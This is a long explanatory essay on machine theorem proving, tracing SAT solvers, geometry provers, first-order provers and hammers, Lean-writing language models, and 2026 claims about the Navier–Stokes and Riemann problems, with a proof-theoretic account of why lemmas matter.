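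Existing solvers could not do this unaided. Heule estimated from early trials that the search would take many decades of processor time, and he shortened it by finding a better way to choose which letters to split the problem on. The same method does not automatically solve related problems, such as finding the weak Schur numbers, which are defined in the same way except that a and b must be different. In 2017 only the first four of these were known. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) cites a recent draft whose title places the fifth above 200 but does not give its exact value.

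In 2024 Marijn Heule and Manfred Scheucher showed that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with no other point inside it. A set of 29 points without such a hexagon was already known, so 30 is the smallest number that guarantees one. The points can lie in infinitely many positions, but a formula needs only one true-or-false variable for each of the 4,060 sets of three points, recording whether they run clockwise or anticlockwise. The search took about 17,300 hours of processor time. Bernardo Subercaseaux and colleagues then used the proof assistant Lean to verify that the formula correctly represents the geometric question, a step that the check of the Pythagorean proof had left out.

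*SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) describes the conjectures suited to this approach as having simple constraints and requiring an enormous search. In all three cases mathematicians also had to find a finite formula that settled the question. Heule and colleagues concede that such a proof gives a person no direct understanding of why the result is true.

### Geometry by diagrams and by algebra

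Tarski had proved elementary geometry decidable, but in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* Davis calls his method utterly unfeasible for a computer. Herbert Gelernter's Geometry Machine, which he described in 1959, worked backwards from the goal through subproblems, like the Logic Theorist. Newell and Simon had preferred logic to geometry because geometry involved diagrams. Gelernter's program stored a diagram as coordinates and used it to reject subproblems. If two angles are unequal in a diagram that satisfies the assumptions, then the assumptions don't imply that they are equal, so the program could drop any subproblem that required them to be. The diagram only guided the search, and each step of the proof still had to follow from the axioms.

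Many geometry proofs need a point or line that is not in the original figure. In 1957, after discussions with Gelernter, the logician Abraham Robinson remarked that these extra points resemble the names, such as f(a), that a first-order prover has to substitute for variables. In both cases there are infinitely many candidates.

In 1978 the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published a method that turns the whole problem into algebra. To prove that the diagonals of a parallelogram ABCD bisect each other, one can proceed as follows:

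1. Give the corners coordinates: A = (0, 0), B = (u, 0), C = (x, y) and D = (v, w).
2. Write the assumptions as polynomials that equal zero. DC is parallel to AB if y − w = 0, and BC is parallel to AD if w(x − u) − vy = 0.
3. Write the conclusion in the same way. The diagonals have the same midpoint if y − w = 0, which is already an assumption, and x − u − v = 0.
4. Divide the conclusion by the assumptions, as in long division. This shows that w(x − u − v) = [w(x − u) − vy] + v(y − w), with no remainder.

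Both terms on the right are zero, so x − u − v is also zero, provided that w is nonzero. If w were zero, the four corners would all be on one line and the theorem could fail. The method finds this condition, which textbooks often omit.

Wu's method needs no extra points or ingenuity. By 1988, Shang-Ching Chou had published a collection of 512 theorems proved by this kind of computer algebra. The method does not cover statements about order or size, such as "P lies between Q and R", because those are inequalities. The polynomials can also become very large, and the resulting proof gives a reader little geometric insight.

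AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University published in January 2024, returned to proofs of the traditional kind. One part applies geometric rules until it can derive nothing new. If that does not prove the theorem, a language model trained on about 100 million computer-generated examples suggests an extra point, and the first part tries again. The program solved 25 of 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. An average gold medallist would have solved 25.9, and Wu's method solved 10, according to the paper.

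That figure for Wu's method was too low. Shiven Sinha and colleagues reported later in 2024 that it solves 15 of the 30 problems, including two of the five that AlphaGeometry had missed. Wu's method and older programs that apply geometric rules together solved 21 on an ordinary laptop, in at most five minutes per problem. Methods without a language model could therefore achieve most of AlphaGeometry's score. The language model still mattered for the hardest problems, and all the methods together solved 27.

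AlphaGeometry2, which Yuri Chervonyi and colleagues described in February 2025, solved 42 of 50 olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 27 for the original program. Its formal language could express 88% of the geometry problems from those years, up from 66%, so the set of 50 still left some out.

### How far mastery goes

SAT solvers can solve nearly all problems from industry, such as checking circuits or finding compatible versions of software packages. Engineers routinely use them without designing a new search for each problem. Competition results probably understate how well the solvers work, because the organisers look for difficult problems.

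Formulas for such purposes usually have a structure that solvers can exploit. A circuit, for example, has many small parts with few connections between them. Fichte and colleagues note that researchers have found kinds of structure that correlate with short running times, but none that guarantees a fast answer from a clause-learning solver. A user therefore often has to run the solver to find out whether a formula is easy.

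Small formulas can be far harder if someone has designed them to be. A good cipher makes it difficult to work out the key from the encrypted message, so a formula that encodes this task is hard to solve. Fichte and colleagues report that solvers still do poorly on some cryptographic formulas and some random ones. On a pigeonhole formula with a few hundred letters, a solver without symmetry detection or a similar technique may not finish in any practical amount of time.

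The mathematical results also fall short of the mastery required here, because experts had to steer the search. Geometry is decidable, and Wu's method proves most textbook theorems about equal lengths, parallel lines and common points without help. But even the best programs of 2025 left some olympiad problems unsolved.

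## Machine proof across mathematics, 1996 to 2026

SAT solvers accept only propositional formulas, and EQP accepted only equations. Most of mathematics needs quantifiers, numbers, functions and induction together. Since 1996 some programmers have extended provers like Otter to cover more of logic and arithmetic, while others have trained language models, which learn to continue a text, to write proofs that a proof assistant can check. By December 2026 language models had produced machine-checked proofs of famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

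### Vampire and E

The best-known successors of Otter and EQP are Vampire, which researchers in Manchester and Vienna develop, and E, which Stephan Schulz wrote in Germany. Both use superposition, a form of paramodulation that, like Knuth–Bendix completion, only replaces the larger side of an equation with the smaller. This restriction rules out many useless steps, and in the early 1990s Leo Bachmair and Harald Ganzinger proved that the method is still complete for all of first-order logic with equality.

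*Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted* (2026) gives a small example in which an equation combines with itself:

1. Take two copies of the same equation, f(f(x)) = g(x) and f(f(y)) = g(y).
2. The inner part f(y) of the second copy unifies with f(f(x)) if y is f(x). The second copy becomes f(f(f(x))) = g(f(x)).
3. Replace f(f(x)) with g(x). The result is f(g(x)) = g(f(x)), so the order of f and g makes no difference.

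Like earlier resolution provers, Vampire deletes redundant clauses as it searches for a contradiction, and a better test for redundancy can let it solve new problems. *Partial Redundancy in Saturation* (Hajdu, Kovács and Voronkov, 2025) introduced a broader definition of redundancy, and Vampire used it to solve 24 problems that no prover had solved before.

*The Vampire Diary* (2025) describes three larger additions to Vampire: reasoning about arithmetic with quantifiers, rules for induction, and the use of a SAT solver to split problems into cases. For example, if the clause P(x) ∨ Q(y) is true, then either P holds for everything or Q does, because the two parts share no variables. The SAT solver picks one part, say P(x), and the first-order prover uses that shorter clause in place of the full one. If this leads to a contradiction, the SAT solver records which choices caused it and tries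 Q(y).

E's developers put much of their effort into improving how the prover chooses its next clause. E can rotate among many rankings of clauses, while Otter alternated between two. An extension called ENIGMA learns from earlier proofs which clauses tend to be useful.

All these additions make errors more likely. *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (2026) counts around 200 inference rules in Vampire. To guard against mistakes, the paper has Vampire write a proof as a series of small theorems, which the proof assistant Lean checks. This works for a core set of the rules. McCune had wanted the same kind of independent check for EQP.

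### What the prover competition measures

Developers test their provers on the TPTP library ("Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers"), which Geoff Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner started in 1993. Sutcliffe also runs CASC, a regular competition that began in 1996. CASC ranks provers by how many problems they solve within a time limit and by their average time on those problems, according to TPTP's *The CADE ATP System Competition*.

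In July 2026 Vampire won every theorem-proving category at the CASC competition, its co-developers reported in FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026). It had also solved the most problems in every division in 2024. These wins show that Vampire is the strongest prover of its kind, but not how much of mathematics it can handle. Libraries of theorems that people wrote for other purposes are a better test of that.

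### Hammers

A person who writes a formal proof in a proof assistant has to justify many small steps, often with theorems from a library of tens of thousands. A first-order prover could fill in such steps, but it cannot search with the whole library at once. The Logic Theorist had already slowed down when its list grew to a few dozen formulas. A "hammer", named after Sledgehammer in the proof assistant Isabelle, deals with this as follows:

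1. Select the library theorems most likely to help, usually by learning from the theorems that earlier proofs used.
2. Translate the goal and the selected theorems into first-order logic.
3. Run one or more provers, such as E and Vampire, for a short time.
4. If a prover succeeds, use its result to build a proof that the proof assistant can check.

Researchers have measured progress mainly on the Mizar library, a large collection of formal mathematics. In some experiments the provers received exactly the theorems that the human proof used, which is easier than selecting them.

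| Year | Who selected the theorems | Share of Mizar theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | The authors of the human proofs | About 40% |
| 2013 | The hammer | 40.6% |
| 2023 | The hammer | About 60% |
| 2023 | The authors of the human proofs | About 75% |
| 2024 | The authors of the human proofs | Over 80% |

The 2013 figure comes from *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40* (2013), and the two 2023 figures come from *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2023). *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention* (2024) tells the earlier history and adds the latest figure. Its gain came from a solver called cvc5, which substitutes particular terms for the variables and tests the results, rather than using superposition. The programs of 1960 also worked by substitution, but cvc5 has much better ways to choose the terms. It solved 3,021 of the 14,163 problems that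 earlier provers had missed.

The later experiments used a fixed set of 57,880 problems, so 60% is nearly 35,000 theorems, from a far broader range of mathematics than the Argonne provers attempted. But a theorem counts as proved if any of many methods proves it, so a user who runs one prover for half a minute will have less success. The library's contributors had also divided their long proofs into short theorems and arranged them in a helpful order, much as Whitehead and Russell had done, so a hammer that proves 60% of these theorems one at a time could not have written 60% of the library. An older survey, *Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field* (2012), warned that success rates were probably much lower for problems with arithmetic.

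### New theorems about loops

First-order provers have also settled open questions, mostly in algebra similar to that of the Robbins problem. Loop theory is the main example. In a quasigroup, the equations a·x = b and y·a = b always have exactly one solution each. A loop is a quasigroup with an identity element, so it is like a group except that the placing of brackets may matter. Such algebra is awkward for people, who are used to rearranging brackets freely, but not for provers.

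In 1996 Kenneth Kunen used Otter to show that every quasigroup that obeys the Moufang law, x·(y·(x·z)) = ((x·y)·x)·z, has an identity element. In 2002 Kunen, Michael Kinyon and J. D. Phillips settled a question about loops that had been open since 1956, again with Otter's help. The mathematicians chose the questions, suggested intermediate results and rewrote the program's output for human readers.

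### The Equational Theories Project

In September 2024 Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a much larger experiment, whose results appear in *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025). It concerned magmas, which are sets with one operation, ⋄, that need not obey any law. Participants took the 4,694 simplest equations one can write with at most four uses of ⋄. For each ordered pair, they tried to determine whether every magma that obeys the first equation also obeys the second. This makes 22,028,942 questions, not counting whether an equation implies itself.

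Some answers are immediate. If x = y ⋄ z for all x, y and z, then any two elements are equal, since both equal y ⋄ z. The magma has only one element and satisfies every law. Other answers need a counterexample. The commutative law x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x does not imply the associative law (x ⋄ y) ⋄ z = x ⋄ (y ⋄ z), because the operation x ⋄ y = −x − y on the integers satisfies the first but not the second. For example, (1 ⋄ 0) ⋄ 0 is 1, but 1 ⋄ (0 ⋄ 0) is −1.

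No method can answer all questions of this kind, and some short equations need long proofs. The equation x = (y ⋄ x) ⋄ ((x ⋄ z) ⋄ z) forces a magma to have only one element, but the only known proofs of this had been found with computer assistance. The participants rewrote one so that a person could follow it.

The project finished in April 2025 with every answer checked in Lean. Including the 4,694 cases in which an equation implies itself, 8,178,279 implications (37.12%) are true and 13,855,357 are false. People and provers contributed very differently to the two groups:

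- For the true implications, provers found all the necessary proofs. Only 10,657 implications needed a direct proof. The rest follow by combining two implications into a third, or by reversing the order of ⋄ throughout.
- For the false implications, programs found most counterexamples by testing small multiplication tables and operations of the form ax + by. People had to design the constructions for about two dozen difficult cases, often with a prover's help. The hardest took several months, and its Lean proof has over 4,000 lines.

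The participants also asked which implications hold for all finite magmas. One question and its mirror image remain open there.

A follow-up study, *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026), settled all the implications among 990 laws for quasigroups. It used two of McCune's programs, Prover9 for the proofs and Mace4 for the counterexamples. Mace4 automatically found a finite counterexample to every false implication, so this study did not need the elaborate constructions of the larger project.

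Provers could therefore reliably prove true implications between very short equations, one part of an undecidable domain, but could not reliably refute the false ones, some of which have only infinite counterexamples.

### Language models that write Lean proofs

A person using Lean writes short commands called tactics, such as "use induction on n" or "apply theorem T". Lean carries out each one and displays the goal, which is what is left to prove. Many tactics need something that does not appear in the goal, such as the bound M in the proof about limits that Bledsoe's program found. There are infinitely many candidates, and a fixed list of rules gives little guidance in choosing one. A language model trained on earlier proofs can suggest likely ones. Since Lean rejects every step that does not work, a model that is often wrong can still produce a correct proof.

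In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-f used this approach with Metamath, an older system for checking proofs. The main difficulty was a shortage of training material, because people had written few formal proofs. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, overcame it by producing its own. Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in November 2025, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*:

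1. They trained a neural network on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
2. Another language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It made several versions of each, about 80 million statements in all. A bad translation changed the problem but still gave AlphaProof something definite to prove or disprove.
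3. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement. The network suggested tactics and estimated how close each position was to a proof, and a search explored the most promising positions.
4. Lean checked the results. The successful proofs became training material, and the improved network went back to the statements it had failed on.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained again, on one problem at a time. It generated a great many variants of it, such as special cases and generalisations, and learned from those it could solve until it could solve the original. This took days of computing for each problem.

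### Olympiad results and their graders

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. The two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, graded the solutions. The result was not quite comparable with a human score, because people had translated the problems into Lean by hand and some solutions took up to three days.

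In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind entered the International Mathematical Olympiad with language models that wrote ordinary prose and did not use Lean. Both solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit and scored 35 points, enough for gold. The olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The olympiad's president said his organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether people had helped. Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* quotes him and adds that the commercial models of the time produced no fully correct solution in a parallel test.

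The same article argues that exams are poor evidence of research ability. It cites Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who recalled that his olympiad gold medal had not made him useful to the research mathematicians at Cambridge. This caution was reasonable in 2025, but within about a year language models were solving research problems.

Harder tests soon lost their value too. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI, asks for definite answers that a program can check, so a high score does not establish that a model could prove its answers. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that this funding became public only later. By October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI said that its existing mathematics benchmarks left little room for improvement and that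 it had then expanded its tests on research problems.

### Open problems in 2026

Open problems avoid one weakness of exams, since nobody can have leaked the answers. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Several larger claims followed. They differ a great deal in how thoroughly anyone had checked them by the start of December:

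| Claim | Machine check | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | Complete Lean proof, prepared by OpenAI | Mathematicians expressed confidence, but detailed study had only begun |
| Hundreds of other open questions (OpenAI, October) | Lean proofs for fewer than half of the main results | Advisory panel had not endorsed them |
| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude, November) | Complete Lean proof, certified by outside groups | No full review by human readers |
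| Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, November) | Depends on an unreleased numerical certificate | None reported |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute accepts either a proof that this never happens or an example in which it does, and the example may include a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims an example of this kind, a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up.

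About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the proof together for 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to put it into Lean. OpenAI's staff steered the search by giving different versions of the question to different groups of agents, passing the most useful ideas between groups, and moving agents over from other problems once a related one about frictionless fluids had been solved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) gives an estimated cost of several million dollars.

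Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid had already built singular flows by adding infinitely many smooth layers, but the resulting force was not smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, the AI-assisted teams relied heavily on this work and supplied the missing step. Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, formed one of those teams and had solved related problems. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from the pair's use of its products. OpenAI denied that anyone had seen their work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models.

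### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation in which it gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Nearly all the results came from one agent responding to a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro. If the reports are accurate, most of this work involved far less steering than the Navier–Stokes proof.

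Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a mistaken sign and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. The rest had only a written argument, and OpenAI warned that some might be wrong.

The claims included proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians had not confirmed them at the time and that OpenAI did not publish its prompts. An independent panel of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the prompts, the model and the computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of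 math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Without the prompts, outsiders cannot tell how much help the model received.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from a simple estimate. It states that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one line in the complex plane. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with Claude, consisting of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note.

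Nobody could read such a proof in a day, but volunteers could check it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on 21 November after four checks:

1. The statement was the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it before the proof existed.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
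3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several separate programs, in different programming languages, checked the exported proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that set theory is consistent.

The third check matters because Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, and a slightly different statement might be much easier to prove. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside the team had reported making this check, but the Lean community's announcement describes it in detail. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.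 The proof therefore contained no hidden assumptions. It also covered a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions.

These checks make an error in the logic very unlikely, but it was less clear how the proof works. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered the parts Claude had worked out. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the code to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version passed the checks again. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the main argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two much longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but says that AI contributed heavily to them and that no full independent human review had taken place.

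Some critics think such a result should not count as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. That is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which the Lean check was meant to settle.

The Clay Institute was more cautious. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", and the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

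### Exams, open problems and new questions

Whether machines had mastered mathematics by December 2026 depends on the kind of problem. The best language models came close to mastering exam problems, by the definition used here. They solved nearly all of them in hours, without anyone guiding the individual steps. The main reservation is that the companies that built the models usually ran the tests themselves.

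The models were far from reliable on open problems that people had chosen. OpenAI's 372 groups of results came from about 4,000 problems. If each group answered one problem, the model succeeded on about 9%. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant, or lower, because some of the unchecked proofs may be wrong. Provers can reliably solve implications between short equations, but no mathematician had identified a class of open problems that the models could reliably solve.

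The best-known results also depended on experts. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and directed Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a news report in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared him to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Claude supplied key steps that Alpöge had not mastered, but nobody has shown that it would have found the proof without his guidance.

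Least is known about how well programs can choose questions and build theories. People selected the 4,694 equations, the 4,000 problems and the Millennium Prize Problems. Programs can easily generate new statements, as Wang's second program did in 1958, but it is hard to measure whether they can pick out the ones worth studying. A related skill is recognising the essential idea in a proof. OpenAI's model used 49 pages to prove the weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

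## Why decidable fragments yielded decades before general mathematics

By 1960 a computer had proved every theorem in the logical chapters of *Principia*, but programs could not prove theorems across most of mathematics until about sixty years later. Propositional calculus and the AE fragment are decidable, while most of mathematics is not. This is the most familiar explanation for the delay, but it accounts for only a small part of it.

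### Undecidability

A decision procedure is guaranteed to give an answer eventually, but undecidability means that a prover for general mathematics may never give one. While EQP was working on the Robbins conjecture, nobody could tell whether it was an hour from a proof or would run forever.

A decision procedure is guaranteed to stop with an answer, but that guarantee is often of little practical use. The procedure for Presburger arithmetic would take longer than anyone could wait on the hardest statements about addition, and a SAT solver can fail to finish on a pigeonhole formula with a few hundred variables. EQP found its proof of the Robbins conjecture even though nobody had a decision procedure for the Robbins equations.

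Early provers also failed on problems where undecidability was no obstacle. For example, the 1962 program of Davis, Logemann and Loveland could not find the short proof that a left inverse in a group is also a right inverse, although a complete search must eventually find it.

This fits Wang's observation that questions in undecidable domains are often easier to settle. He added in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* that no "garden-variety" theorem of number theory had turned out to be unprovable from the usual axioms. Logicians have since found a few natural-looking exceptions, but they are too rare to explain why provers failed on textbook exercises.

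Because first-order logic is undecidable, even the shortest proofs of some short theorems are enormously long. If one could calculate, from a theorem's length, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, a program could decide whether any formula is a theorem by checking every proof up to that limit. No program can do this for all formulas. But this argument does not show that the theorems with enormously long proofs are ones anyone wants to prove.

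Wang listed four differences between calculating and proving, and did not consider the lack of decision procedures essential. He thought the most fundamental difference was perhaps that efficient methods exist for calculation, whereas proofs usually depend on short cuts, the most important of which are lemmas.

### What lemmas save

In Gentzen's system, a lemma enters a proof through the cut rule. If A follows from some assumptions, and C follows from A together with other assumptions, then C follows from all the assumptions together. Gentzen showed that one can always remove such steps, a process called cut elimination. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) sets out the standard argument. If the lemma is "B implies E", the procedure moves the cut up the proof to the place where one side establishes the implication and the other side uses it. It then replaces the cut with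 one on B and one on E. B and E are both simpler than the original lemma, so the process eventually ends.

Cut elimination made Wang's programs possible, but it makes proofs longer. If a proof uses a lemma several times, removing the lemma means copying the lemma's proof everywhere it was used.

Suppose that D is true of 0, and that if D is true of any number x, it is also true of x + 1. To prove D(1,024), one can use the second assumption twice to get the lemma that D(x) implies D(x + 2), then use that lemma twice to get another, that D(x) implies D(x + 4). The tenth such lemma is that D(x) implies D(x + 1,024), and the whole proof takes about twenty steps. Without lemmas, it takes 1,024 steps, one from each number to the next. All 1,024 are necessary, because if the step from 500 to 501 were missing, D could be true up to 500 and false afterwards without contradicting the other steps.

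Resolution can find this shortcut by combining the clause "D(x) implies D(x + 1)" with a copy of itself. But every resolvent has two parents, so a resolution proof of n steps can stand for at most 2<sup>n</sup> instances of the original clauses, which limits the savings.

More complicated lemmas can save far more. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov published examples in which removing the lemmas lengthens a proof beyond any fixed tower of exponentials. An example similar to Orevkov's, which uses the ordinary rules for addition and powers of 2, runs as follows:

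1. Let D₁(y) mean that for every x, D(x) implies D(x + 2<sup>y</sup>).
2. D₁(0) is the original assumption, because 2<sup>0</sup> = 1. If D₁(y) is true, using it twice gives D₁(y + 1), because 2<sup>y</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> = 2<sup>y+1</sup>. D₁ therefore has the same two properties as D. It is true of 0, and it passes from each number to the next.
3. Define D₂ from D₁ in the same way, then D₃ from D₂, and so on. The argument in step 2 works at every level.
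4. With five levels, D₅(0) gives D₄(1), which gives D₃(2), then D₂(4), D₁(16) and finally D(65,536).

A sixth level proves D(2<sup>65,536</sup>) in only a few more lines, although the formulas roughly double in length. A proof without lemmas needs 2<sup>65,536</sup> steps, a number with 19,729 digits. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) gives the general result that no elementary function (roughly, one built from a fixed number of exponentials) bounds the size of the smallest cut-free proofs. Resolution can save only one exponential, so the same is true of resolution proofs. The lemmas about D₁ and D₂ are not clauses, so a resolution prover never derives them.

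### Boolos's curious inference

The logician George Boolos gave an example in *A Curious Inference* (1987) where even first-order lemmas are not enough. With s(x) for the number after x, it has five premises:

1. f(n, 1) = s(1)
2. f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x)))
3. f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x))
4. D(1)
5. If D(x), then D(s(x)).

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), where 5 stands for s(s(s(s(1)))). If D means "is a whole number", the inference looks obvious, because premises 4 and 5 cover every whole number and f(5, 5) is one of them.

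The difficulty is the size of f(5, 5). The first three premises make f(1, x) equal to 2x and f(2, x) equal to 2<sup>x</sup>. Then f(3, x) is an exponential tower of x twos, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is much larger. A proof that lists its instances must use premise 5 for every number below f(5, 5), for the same reason that every step up to 1,024 was needed.

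Lemmas like those about D₁ and D₂ do not make the first-order proof feasible, because each level adds one exponential and the proof would need more levels than anyone could write down. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) reports Boolos's estimate that any derivation in an ordinary first-order system would contain at least f(4, 4) symbols.

Boolos's short proof fills less than a page and uses two new concepts. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and also contains s(x) whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. In outline, a version of the proof is:

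1. For each x, let P<sub>x</sub> be the set of all y for which f(x, y) is in N.
2. P₁ is inductive. It contains 1 because f(1, 1) = s(1), which is in N. If f(1, y) is in N, so is s(s(f(1, y))), which is f(1, s(y)).
3. If P<sub>x</sub> is inductive, so is the next set, P<sub>s(x)</sub>. It contains 1 because f(s(x), 1) = s(1). If f(s(x), y) is in N, it belongs to every inductive set, including P<sub>x</sub>. So f(x, f(s(x), y)) is in N, and by premise 3 this is f(s(x), s(y)).
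4. Four uses of step 3 show that P₅ is inductive. Since 5 is in N, it belongs to P₅, which means that f(5, 5) is in N.
5. By premises 4 and 5, the things of which D is true form an inductive set. That set therefore contains f(5, 5).

The definition of N refers to all sets, and step 3 then applies it to a set that was itself defined using N. First-order logic has no variables for sets or properties, so it cannot express this definition. Benzmüller and Kerber show in *A Lost Proof* that trying to imitate it with first-order definitions leads to circularity.

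In their 2001 paper, they compared Boolos's problem with the success on the Robbins conjecture and judged that automating it was very far out of reach. They knew of no program that could find the proof as a person might, by noticing that the problem would be easy with induction and then looking for a substitute. Allowing a prover to introduce arbitrary new concepts makes short proofs available, but it also vastly increases the number of branches in the search.

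Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, tested how much help a prover needs. Higher-order provers, which do have variables for properties, could not solve the problem unaided. Given definitions of an inductive set and of the property that f(x, y) is in N, E found a proof in 13.8 seconds, Zipperposition in 85.7 and Leo-III in 231. When the two were combined in a single definition, E took 0.2 or 0.3 seconds, depending on the format, and the other provers failed. Given the right concepts, the provers found the necessary lemmas without help.

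The 2022 paper concluded that full automation seemed within reach. In 2026 Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, still described the existing techniques for introducing such concepts as generally far too weak. They blame the tradition of building provers around cut elimination, which makes search manageable by excluding some short proofs.

### Lemmas in ordinary proofs

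Boolos designed his inference to be extreme, and most ordinary proofs are much less so. Aryal measured 143,448 proofs of at least ten steps in Mathlib. Only 17% contain an intermediate claim, and about three quarters of those claims are used only once, so they organise the proof without shortening it. Avoiding every repetition could halve the length of only about 2% of the proofs. A few proofs, however, contain hundreds of nested claims, and removing these claims would make the proofs at least 2<sup>300</sup> times longer.

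These figures probably understate the value of lemmas. Aryal counted a repetition only if two parts of a proof were identical, whereas mathematicians usually apply a general lemma to different cases. The calculation also treated each theorem from elsewhere in the library as a single step. Even so, the figures suggest that missing the enormous savings Statman and Orevkov found was not the usual reason provers failed.

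Lemmas also make proofs easier to find. With three choices at each step, splitting a 20-step proof into two 10-step proofs reduces the number of sequences to try from about 3.5 billion to about 118,000. A person who supplies the right halfway lemma therefore removes nearly all of the search, as expert users did for Boyer and Moore's program. A program working alone has to choose from infinitely many possible lemmas, most of them useless.

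Programs can sometimes restore lemmas after finding a proof without them. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) describes an algorithm that, for one family of theorems, turns cut-free proofs of more than 2<sup>n</sup> steps into proofs whose length grows linearly with n. But the algorithm starts from the long proof, so it does not help a prover that cannot find that proof.

### Finding the relevant facts

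Wang's programs proved every theorem from scratch, which was possible because the *Principia* theorems needed no outside facts. A theorem in analysis may depend on five earlier results from a library of 50,000. There are more than 10<sup>21</sup> ways to choose five, and giving a prover the entire library fills its search with irrelevant steps. Researchers call the problem of choosing the relevant results premise selection.

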